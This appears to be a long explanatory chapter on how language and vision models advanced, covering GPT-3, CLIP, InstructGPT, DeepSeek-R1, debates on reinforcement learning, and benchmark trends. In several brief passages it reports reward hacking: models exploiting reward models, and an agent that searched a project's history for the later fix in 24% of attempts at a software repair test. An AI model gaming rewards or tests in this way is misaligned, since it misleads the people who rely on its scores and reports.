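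The SuperGLUE result shows why the approach attracted attention anyway. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, while a fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0 after training on about 125,000 examples in total. GPT-3 had far more weights and training text, so this is not a fair comparison of the methods. But it shows that a team with almost no labelled data could get results that had needed a large labelled dataset two years earlier.

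The web contains many benchmark questions, so some of GPT-3's scores might have come from memorized answers. The team tried to remove the overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They instead rescored the model on the questions with no detected overlap. Most results barely changed, but its score on PIQA fell by three points, about the size of its lead there, so that record is doubtful.

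It is also unclear how much GPT-3 learned from the examples in its prompt and how much they only helped it identify tasks it had already learned in training. It must have learned translation during pretraining, since a few dozen examples can't teach a language. Invented puzzles are better evidence of learning from examples. When the team inserted random punctuation between the letters of a word, creating strings unlikely to be common on the web, GPT-3 recovered the word 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues concluded that the balance probably varies from task to task.

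Researchers soon found that the wording of a prompt could also improve a model's reasoning. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), large models were better at solving mathematical problems when the prompt included examples with written-out intermediate steps, or when it included the sentence "Let's think step by step."

GPT-3's abilities came almost entirely from scale. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop found this remarkable and that several expected the trend to continue.

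### Images and captions

Computer vision still relied on labelled pretraining. One team had used the hashtags on billions of Instagram photographs as labels, but kept only those that matched a fixed list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used whole captions instead in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained their system, OpenAI's CLIP, on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet.

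The team first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, which proved slow because people can describe one picture in many ways. Matching pictures with captions was about twelve times as efficient. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length. The training program takes N pairs and computes a similarity sᵢⱼ between every image i and every caption j. For each image, the loss is

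−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

and each caption has a matching loss over the images. This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier, except that CLIP's "classes" are whatever captions happen to be in the batch, and each batch has 32,768 of them.

To classify a new picture, a user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the picture. The wording affects accuracy. For example, ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Writing better captions and averaging over 80 wordings raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost five points.

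CLIP got 76.2% of ImageNet pictures right on its first guess without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. This matched ResNet-50, a widely used version of the network that won the 2015 contest. A 2017 attempt without the labelled images had reached 11.5%, but it used a tenth of the data and probably less than a thousandth of the computation. The best system trained with labels scored 88.4%.

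Without labels, CLIP beat a classifier trained with labels on ResNet-50's features on 16 of 27 data sets. It did poorly on satellite images, tumour detection, counting objects and the German traffic signs that a small supervised network had recognised better than people in 2011. General pretraining had made labels less necessary, but they still helped. On most data sets, a simple classifier trained with labels on CLIP's own features scored 10 to 25 points higher than CLIP without labels.

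### One model for many tasks

Before 2018, a team with a new language task usually designed a network for it and trained most of the weights from scratch. With ELMo, teams still designed a network for each task but gave it better inputs from a pretrained model. GPT and BERT removed most of the design work, but each task still needed labelled examples and its own fine-tuned copy of the model. With GPT-3, users could switch tasks just by changing the prompt, using the same weights.

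This saved labels and expert time but not computing. A hundred fine-tuned copies of the large BERT would contain 34 billion weights in total, a fifth as many as GPT-3, and each copy takes much less computing to run. Brown and colleagues listed the expense of running GPT-3 among its limitations. Its advantage was in tasks for which nobody had thought it worthwhile to build a data set.

In 2021 Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University proposed the name "foundation model" for systems such as BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP. They thought "pretrained model" described the technique but not the change in practice, and they wanted a term for an unfinished model that others build on. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, objected that the models had no foundation, because their language was not connected to perception or action. Brown and colleagues had already conceded much of this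 about GPT-3, which was not trained on video or physical interaction. The two sides were partly talking about different things, since a model can be the basis of many products without being a sound basis for intelligence.

### Human choices in unlabelled data

The word "unsupervised" is also disputed. Radford, Kim and colleagues found that four earlier groups had trained on images and text in similar ways, but each used a different term for its method: unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised or supervised. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that unlabelled data still carry human supervision. Photographers centre their subjects, web searches for "cup" mostly return cups with the handle on the right, and collectors decide which pictures to keep. The training task adds further assumptions. Many methods teach a network to treat a picture and its mirror image as the same, which is sensible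 for dogs but wrong for road signs. Lao also shows that DINO, a family of image models trained without labels, did worse on ImageNet when its training data grew to include more pictures without a central object.

CLIP is a good example, although Lao does not analyse it in detail. OpenAI collected its image-text pairs by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, including every entry in WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet's classes come. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels, but people had made sure that its training data covered ImageNet's subjects.

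Lao's argument about vision applies equally to text. GPT-3's developers kept web pages that resembled sources they considered good, reducing 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. They also chose how often to train on each source, so a collection of pages gathered by following links made up 4% of the available tokens but 22% of the training mix.

One could reply that the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning means little, because all learning requires human choices. Lao agrees that it does, but argues that this makes disclosure more important, since a new method may otherwise get credit for something it inherited from its data. Even so, pretraining has a practical advantage, because choosing sources and filters for 300 billion tokens takes far less work than labelling them, and the same choices serve every later task.

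The loss used in next-word prediction counts every token equally, whether it is a comma or the crucial fact in an answer, and it rewards likely text whether or not the text is useful. This became a problem as models improved. Brown and colleagues expected pure prediction to reach its limits for this reason, and the remedies they suggested in 2020 included learning the goal from people and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

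## Reinforcement learning on pretrained models, 2022 to 2026

A model that has learned to predict web text continues a prompt in whatever way is likely on the web. Given "Write a short story where a bear goes to the beach", it may write the story, or it may add more instructions of the same kind, since such sentences often appear online in lists of writing exercises. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The team at OpenAI trained GPT-3 towards the second goal and called the result InstructGPT.

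### Learning from human preferences

The training had three steps. First, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers that 40 contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote the others.

Comparing answers takes less work than writing them, so in the second step the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The team then trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and gives a score r(x, y). The usual loss for such a network is

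−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where y₊ is the answer that people preferred and y₋ the one they rejected. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, σ gives it an 88% chance of being the favourite and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

In the third step, the model answered 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) made high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model provided a fast way to score writing, the lack of which had been one of the obstacles that confined reinforcement learning to games. OpenAI's reward was based on human ratings, unlike the automatic score that Google's translation team had tried in 2016.

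Raters preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples. InstructGPT also won about 73% of comparisons with a model trained only on demonstrations, so demonstrations alone do not explain the preference. Most of the raters had supplied the training data, but raters who had not supplied any gave similar verdicts.

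Most of this gain would not have shown up on benchmarks. The third step lowered scores on SQuAD and several other public tests until the team mixed in some ordinary next-word prediction. Two models fine-tuned on large collections of benchmark tasks won only 27% and 30% of their comparisons with the demonstration-trained model. Nearly half of what customers asked for was open-ended writing, which those collections mostly lacked. This approach therefore gained its following through human comparisons rather than through benchmark scores, as AlexNet and BERT had.

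### Rewarding answers that a program can check

A reward model only approximates its raters' judgments, and a model trained against it for long enough learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running code on a set of tests.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains one algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several solutions to the same question, and the checker gives each a reward rᵢ. Each solution then gets an advantage

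Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and a gradient step raises or lowers the probability of the whole solution in proportion to Aᵢ. Further terms keep each step small and stop the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

Suppose the question is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20, which is 210, and the model writes four solutions.

| Solution | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
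|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes ten pairs that each add up to 21 | 210 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Makes ten pairs but counts each as 20 | 200 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Adds the numbers one by one and slips | 209 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Guesses without any working | 210 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |

Training makes the first and last solutions more probable, even though the last is only a lucky guess. Guesses usually fail, so over many questions sound reasoning should gain more probability than guessing. If only the first solution had been right, the average would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the first solution's advantage would be 1.73 and each of the others' would be −0.58. Training therefore increases the probability of a correct solution more when correct solutions are rare. If all four had been wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

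PPO usually needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. The group average replaces that network.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) presented o1, a model that reasons at length in writing before it answers. Its best-known result was on AIME, a 15-question contest for strong American high-school students. The earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems (9.3% in a table in the same announcement). o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. Raters did not prefer the preview version of o1 on some ordinary language tasks.

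OpenAI published few details of the method. DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025, including an experiment called R1-Zero that used no demonstrations. The team took a pretrained model with 671 billion weights and rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting its working between set markers. At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, it wrote about 5.3 million solutions, close to the number of games AlphaGo Zero had played in three days.

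R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, or to 86.7% when it answered each problem several times and its most common answer was counted. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to write "wait" and recheck earlier steps, though the reward depended only on the final answer and the format. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum solution length to 65,536 tokens, so part of the rise may have come from fewer solutions being cut off before they were finished.

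DeepSeek did not fine-tune R1-Zero on worked solutions, but the base model's pretraining text included many of them. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that this text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and wrote poorly on general subjects. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added thousands of example conversations and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, some of it on human-style preferences. These changes barely affected the AIME score, which ended at 79.8%, but raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following general instructions, from 24.7% to 87.6%. The team used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer use led the model to exploit them. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*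 that later reasoning models still rely heavily on learning from preferences.

By 2026 developers were applying the recipe to agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes the tests that followed, which use whole pieces of professional work. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex appeared in the same week of February 2026 with almost equal headline scores. On one interactive task, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% inside software that people had built for that task, so an agent's score depends on the software around it as well as its training. Agents also cheat on tests. In 24% of its attempts at a software repair test, one model searched the project's history for the fix that was made later.

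### Whether this training adds abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In an invented example with two problems, the original model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%, while the trained model solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's expected score is 45% and the original model's is 16%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

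Yue and colleagues found this crossing in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. On one training set, single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. They concluded that the training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions widened the range.

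One reply is that a model given hundreds of attempts at an AIME problem may hit the right answer by chance, since the answers are whole numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a right answer only if a second model judged the working correct too. By this measure, the trained model scored higher than the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also proved that the group-average algorithm favours correct working if correct working leads to right answers more often than faulty working does.

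Guessing probably explains only part of the crossing. Yue and colleagues read the working on the hardest grade-school problems that the original model solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess will rarely pass every test. The proof's assumption is reasonable for mathematics but does not hold everywhere. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) identifies tasks on which the answer hardly depends on the written working. On those tasks, training without any working improved accuracy about as much as training with it.

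Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) changed the training instead, in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A model learns nothing from a group of solutions that are all wrong, so ordinary training skips problems beyond the model's reach. In each of three rounds, the researchers found problems near the limit of what the model could solve, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. This shows that training can extend the limit, but the new ideas came from the teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher helps.

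Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the original, and a later study reported that prolonged training does expand the set of solvable problems. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) checked 20 released models, including ProRL v2, which had such prolonged training. Yang divided each gain into finishing within the length limit, answering correctly more often when finished, and solving problems that the original model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. Under tight limits, 82% of the change came from finishing, as did ProRL v2's whole gain on physics at its training limit. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up on closer checking. However, all 20 models had started from versions that already wrote out long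 reasoning, which left less for reinforcement learning to add.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced most of the gain from reinforcement learning to a small share of tokens. Training had raised a small model's accuracy on AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the original model write, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain alone. The original model evidently already had the skills to write the other 96% of the text, though a few early choices can redirect everything that follows.

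Most of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion weights or fewer, many of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. Lambert warns that some Qwen models improved on benchmarks even when researchers gave rewards at random, which suggests that the models' pretraining data included the test questions. The results are therefore weak evidence about the largest models, which train for longer on more varied tasks.

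The two sides also mean different things by "ability". Someone with a reliable checker can pick out one right answer among 256 attempts, but someone who asks only once cannot, and for them R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% was a new ability. Even rare behaviour can matter a lot once training amplifies it. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* studies the task of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. When step-by-step solutions are rare in the training text, next-word prediction needs enormous resources to learn the task, but adding reinforcement learning makes it learnable.

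Differences in pretraining exposure may explain some of the conflicting results. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning failed in settings almost absent from pretraining, but generalised well once they made up about 1% of the data, with gains of up to 60% in problems solved within 128 attempts. There were no gains on tasks that the model had already mastered or on those too far from what it knew. On this evidence, reinforcement learning can extend abilities that a model began to learn in pretraining, but it needs some relevant earlier exposure to do so.

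### The return of self-play

Training on checkable answers still requires people to write the questions. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which one pretrained language model both writes and solves programming puzzles. The model proposes a short program and an input. A computer runs the program and records the output, rejecting programs that fail, are unsafe or give different results when run again. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that gives a known output, or reconstruct the program from a description and example inputs and outputs. The system saves valid puzzles and shows some of them to the model as examples when it writes new ones.

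Running the code is a fast and decisive way to check whether it is correct, as applying the rules was in Go. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a system trained this way has to start from a pretrained model.

DeepMind's AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in a language that a computer can check. Like a self-play program, it produces nearly all of its own training data, though it has no opponent. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

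### A new paradigm or a later stage of pretraining

Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, place these systems at the start of a third era. The first was the era of simulation, when programs learned games from their own play. In the second, the era of human data, language models gained breadth by imitating people but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton argue that useful human data is running out, and that human raters limit how good a system can become because they cannot reward a strategy whose merit they do not see. They expect agents to learn over years from the measured consequences of their actions, such as a student's exam results or a patient's heart rate.

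Shunyu Yao, a researcher who worked on language agents, gives human text a larger role. In *The Second Half*, Yao writes that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes", and that one recipe works for software, creative writing, olympiad mathematics and using a mouse and keyboard. *Why Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, attributes this to large-scale language pretraining combined with reasoning. DQN also used one design for many games, but it had to learn each game from scratch. A pretrained model has already learned what a proof or a web page is, and it can reason about a new task in words before acting.

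Most of the experiments on small models support Yao's view, since reinforcement learning drew mainly on what the models had learned in pretraining. AlphaProof is better evidence for Silver and Sutton's view, but it too began with human proofs, and it works in a field where a computer can check every step. Few of the rewards that Silver and Sutton propose for everyday life are as quick to obtain or as hard to cheat as those checks.

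The research group Epoch AI regards reasoning models as continuous with earlier innovations. Its main argument is that they will not greatly change how companies divide computing between developing models and serving users. It also cites an estimate that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining one model. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes the usual order as pretraining, fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which makes reinforcement learning look like a finishing stage.

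According to that post, the main difference between the stages is that pretraining fits a fixed body of text, while reinforcement learning uses what the model has just written. The training signal and the data source are therefore new. The typical task is to write long solutions to checkable problems, and o1 and R1 are achievements that others copied. This makes reinforcement learning on pretrained models a new paradigm by the definition used here, though it cannot start without pretraining.

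## Benchmark scores over time and whether they jumped when methods changed

If a new approach makes a sudden difference, the record scores on benchmarks should jump when it arrives. AI Impacts measures such jumps in years of earlier progress:

jump = (gain over the old record) / (earlier gain per year) − (years since the old record)

Suppose the record has been rising by 2 points a year and then rises by 10 points in one year. That is five years of progress at the earlier rate. One year of progress was expected anyway, so the jump is equal to four extra years.

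### AlexNet's jump in years

The size of AlexNet's jump in 2012 depends on the scale used for the best top-5 errors in the ImageNet contest.

| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain to 2011 | Gain to 2012 | Years of earlier progress | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 4.818 | 4.689 | 4.036 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
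| 100 divided by the error | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts rounds these jumps to 3, 4 and 6 years. Extending the old trend to 2012 gives nearly the same error on all three scales, between 23.4% and 23.8%. The jumps differ because a straight line on the second or third scale means that each further point of error takes longer to remove, so the old trend would have taken longer to reach 16.4%. AI Impacts finds those two scales more plausible, since going from 2% to 1% error is probably harder than going from 50% to 49%. A straight line in the raw error would also have reached zero around 2021 and then become negative.

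The bigger problem is that the earlier trend has only two points, which give only one yearly gain. The jump in raw error would have been 6.4 years if the 2011 winner's error had been 26.8%, and 1.5 years if it had been 24.8%. The classes changed between the two contests, which could easily have moved the error by a point, so the true uncertainty is wider than the range from 3 to 6 years. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of more than ten years, and AlexNet's was smaller on every scale.

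The choice of scale also affects whether AlexNet's 2012 result looks like a single leap or the start of a faster trend. From 2011 to 2015, the winners lowered the error by 2.4, 9.4, 4.7, 5.0 and 3.1 percentage points, which suggests a single leap followed by slower progress. As shares of the previous year's error, the same reductions were 9%, 36%, 29%, 43% and 47%, which suggests that AlexNet began a faster trend, with larger reductions in 2014 and 2015. A forecaster would expect progress to return to its old rate after a single leap, but not after the start of a faster trend. In 2012 there were no later scores to show which description was right.

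### AlphaGo's lead on equal hardware

Go programs have Elo ratings. A lead of d points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), or about 76% for a lead of 200. Brundage used DeepMind's published ratings to ask how much of AlphaGo's lead came from its hardware.

| Program | Ordinary processors | Graphics processors | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | slightly under 48 | none | strong amateur |
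| AlphaGo, smallest version tested | 48 | 1 | about 2,200 Elo, slightly above Crazy Stone |
| AlphaGo, usual single-machine version | 48 | 8 | low professional |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 | well over 3,000 Elo |

Additional hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating by more than 800 points, enough for an expected score of about 99% against the version with the least hardware. With one graphics processor, AlphaGo was rated only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, the best of the earlier programs in DeepMind's comparison. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was probably better than earlier programs on equal hardware, but by much less than the headline comparison suggested.

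The comparison also left out the newest competing programs. In the months before AlphaGo's victory became public, an experimental version of Zen and Facebook's program darkforest had both improved by adding neural networks. The strongest version of darkforest had gained two or three amateur ranks with only one or two people working on it, compared with 15 to 20 on AlphaGo. Brundage thought AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of the trend in reported results, but that trend came from small teams using small machines. One 2011 extrapolation had missed the date by only a year.

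However, adjusting for hardware can understate how much a new method contributed. Nobody had run Crazy Stone on 280 graphics processors, and it might have gained little from them. If so, part of AlphaGo's achievement was a method that could turn more computing into better play. Brundage also noted that AlphaGo outperformed every earlier program even without its tree search, which is hard to explain by hardware alone.

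Just before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Brundage extrapolated the relationship between its hardware and its rating from two seconds per move to about five minutes. The projected rating reached Lee's level, roughly 3,500, without any improvement in the algorithm. AlphaGo won, but DeepMind had also improved the algorithm, so the match did not test the projection.

### The Epoch index and the arrival of reasoning models

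Few benchmarks last long enough to cover two approaches, so Epoch AI combines many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, an S-shaped curve relates the expected score to a model's general capability. Epoch can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models connect the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

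Epoch AI analysed 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a record. Two straight lines that meet in April 2024 fitted the records better than one. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 1.3 to 3.1. When Epoch repeated the comparison on resampled data, two lines fitted better 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the criterion. Epoch did not compare them with a smoothly accelerating curve, so this result alone does not prove a sudden change.

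The timing also fits poorly with the idea that reasoning models caused the change, because the 90% interval for the break ends in August 2024 and OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September. But the method may have dated the break too early. It fits two lines that have to meet, so it cannot represent a sudden step and will tend to bend upwards before one.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a sudden jump in scores. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and tested how well each predicted later results. On the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The cause is uncertain, because several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure and developers began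 using more computing per answer in the same months that reasoning models appeared.

In an update using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When the first reasoning models came out, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6. By the same calculation used for AlexNet, this 4.7-point gap equaled about nine months of earlier progress, much less than AlexNet's jump. By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above an extension of the old one, or nearly three years of earlier progress. On this index, reasoning models changed the rate of progress much more than they raised the initial level.

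On 4 November 2026 Epoch began calculating the index with a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that scores moved by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, and still describes progress as faster since reasoning models appeared. The new method almost certainly does not remove the speed-up, because the record scores since GPT-4 span more than 35 points. The exact date of the speed-up, April 2024, is less certain because it also depends on weaker models from 2021 and 2022, which the one-point figure does not cover.

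Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released five days after the change, scored 174. The September trend line predicted about 168, and the top of its 90% range was almost exactly 174. The higher score could mean a further acceleration, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For example, a model that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks has a horizon of two hours, the midpoint on the curve's logarithmic time scale.

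On METR's original tasks, the horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to five minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's o1 reached 39 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached almost five hours in November 2025. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but the pace increased within that period. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. He had seen reasonable arguments that much larger reinforcement learning runs would produce a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. He wrote that progress had sped up without any very large jumps.

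By November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain, because some tasks have few successful human attempts and others have none. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. The analysis did not test whether METR gave harder tasks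 to stronger experts, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

A model's time horizon need not grow evenly with its ability, even when the horizon is measured correctly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

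The leading models crossed most of that easy stretch during 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up that year may come from using task length as the scale. That can't explain the later growth, because from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5 the horizon doubled about every four months on tasks where longer did mean harder.

### Saturation

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

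| Benchmark | Launch | Early leading score | Score near the ceiling | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (language tasks) | April 2018 | 72.8 (GPT) | 88.4 in mid-2019; human score 87.1 | just over 1 year |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | September 2020 | 43.9% (GPT-3) | about 92% in September 2024 (o1) | 4 years |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | late 2023 | about 2% | 93.9% in 2026 | about 2½ years |
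| CORE-Bench (reproducing research results) | September 2024 | 21.5% | 95.5% in December 2025 | 15 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% in September 2026 | 14 months |

Clark's *Import AI 455* gives the SWE-Bench and CORE-Bench figures, and QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026) reports the FrontierMath result. How long each benchmark lasted depends on how hard its designers made it as well as on how fast models improved. FrontierMath's designers aimed far beyond the models of 2025, but their hardest tier lasted only 14 months.

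A benchmark's ceiling is often below 100%. Clark notes that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong or ambiguous, so scores near the top partly measure agreement with mistakes. When scores on the GLUE benchmark neared their ceiling, its creators replaced it with the harder SuperGLUE.

Saturation can make steady progress look like a breakthrough followed by stagnation. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year, and its score follows the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the model's ability minus the test's difficulty.

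| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | – |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 6 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |

The gain doubles in year 3 although the rate of improvement has not changed. A real change in the rate can also fail to show up as a jump in scores. If a new method doubled the rate in year 7, ability would reach 4 and the score 98.2%. The gain would be 10.1 points, down from 15.0 the year before, so a chart of scores would show a slowdown in the year the new method arrived.

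Combining benchmarks on a common ability scale reduces this problem, but perfect scores on saturated tests are still hard to handle. The S-shaped curve relating ability to score never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply unlimited ability, and the program has to substitute a slightly lower figure. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that the choice of this figure affects Epoch's new index.

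### Changes of benchmark

Replacing a saturated test can also distort the trend. METR's older task set was nearly saturated by early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on those tasks at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Comparing that figure with the 27 hours METR reported on its new tasks nine months later gives a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice METR's estimate. This apparent slowdown comes from the change of tasks and the noise in the older figure.

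The same model can also have very different time horizons on different tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses unusual machine learning problems, estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure. Its estimate for o1-preview is 6.2 hours, compared with 22 minutes on METR's original tasks. Horizons on the WeirdML tasks double about every five months, so the two sources agree more closely on growth rates than on the horizons themselves.

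The choice of tests may also favour the new method. The three measures on which Epoch found a speed-up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. A fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Models get just five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models to work under these conditions.

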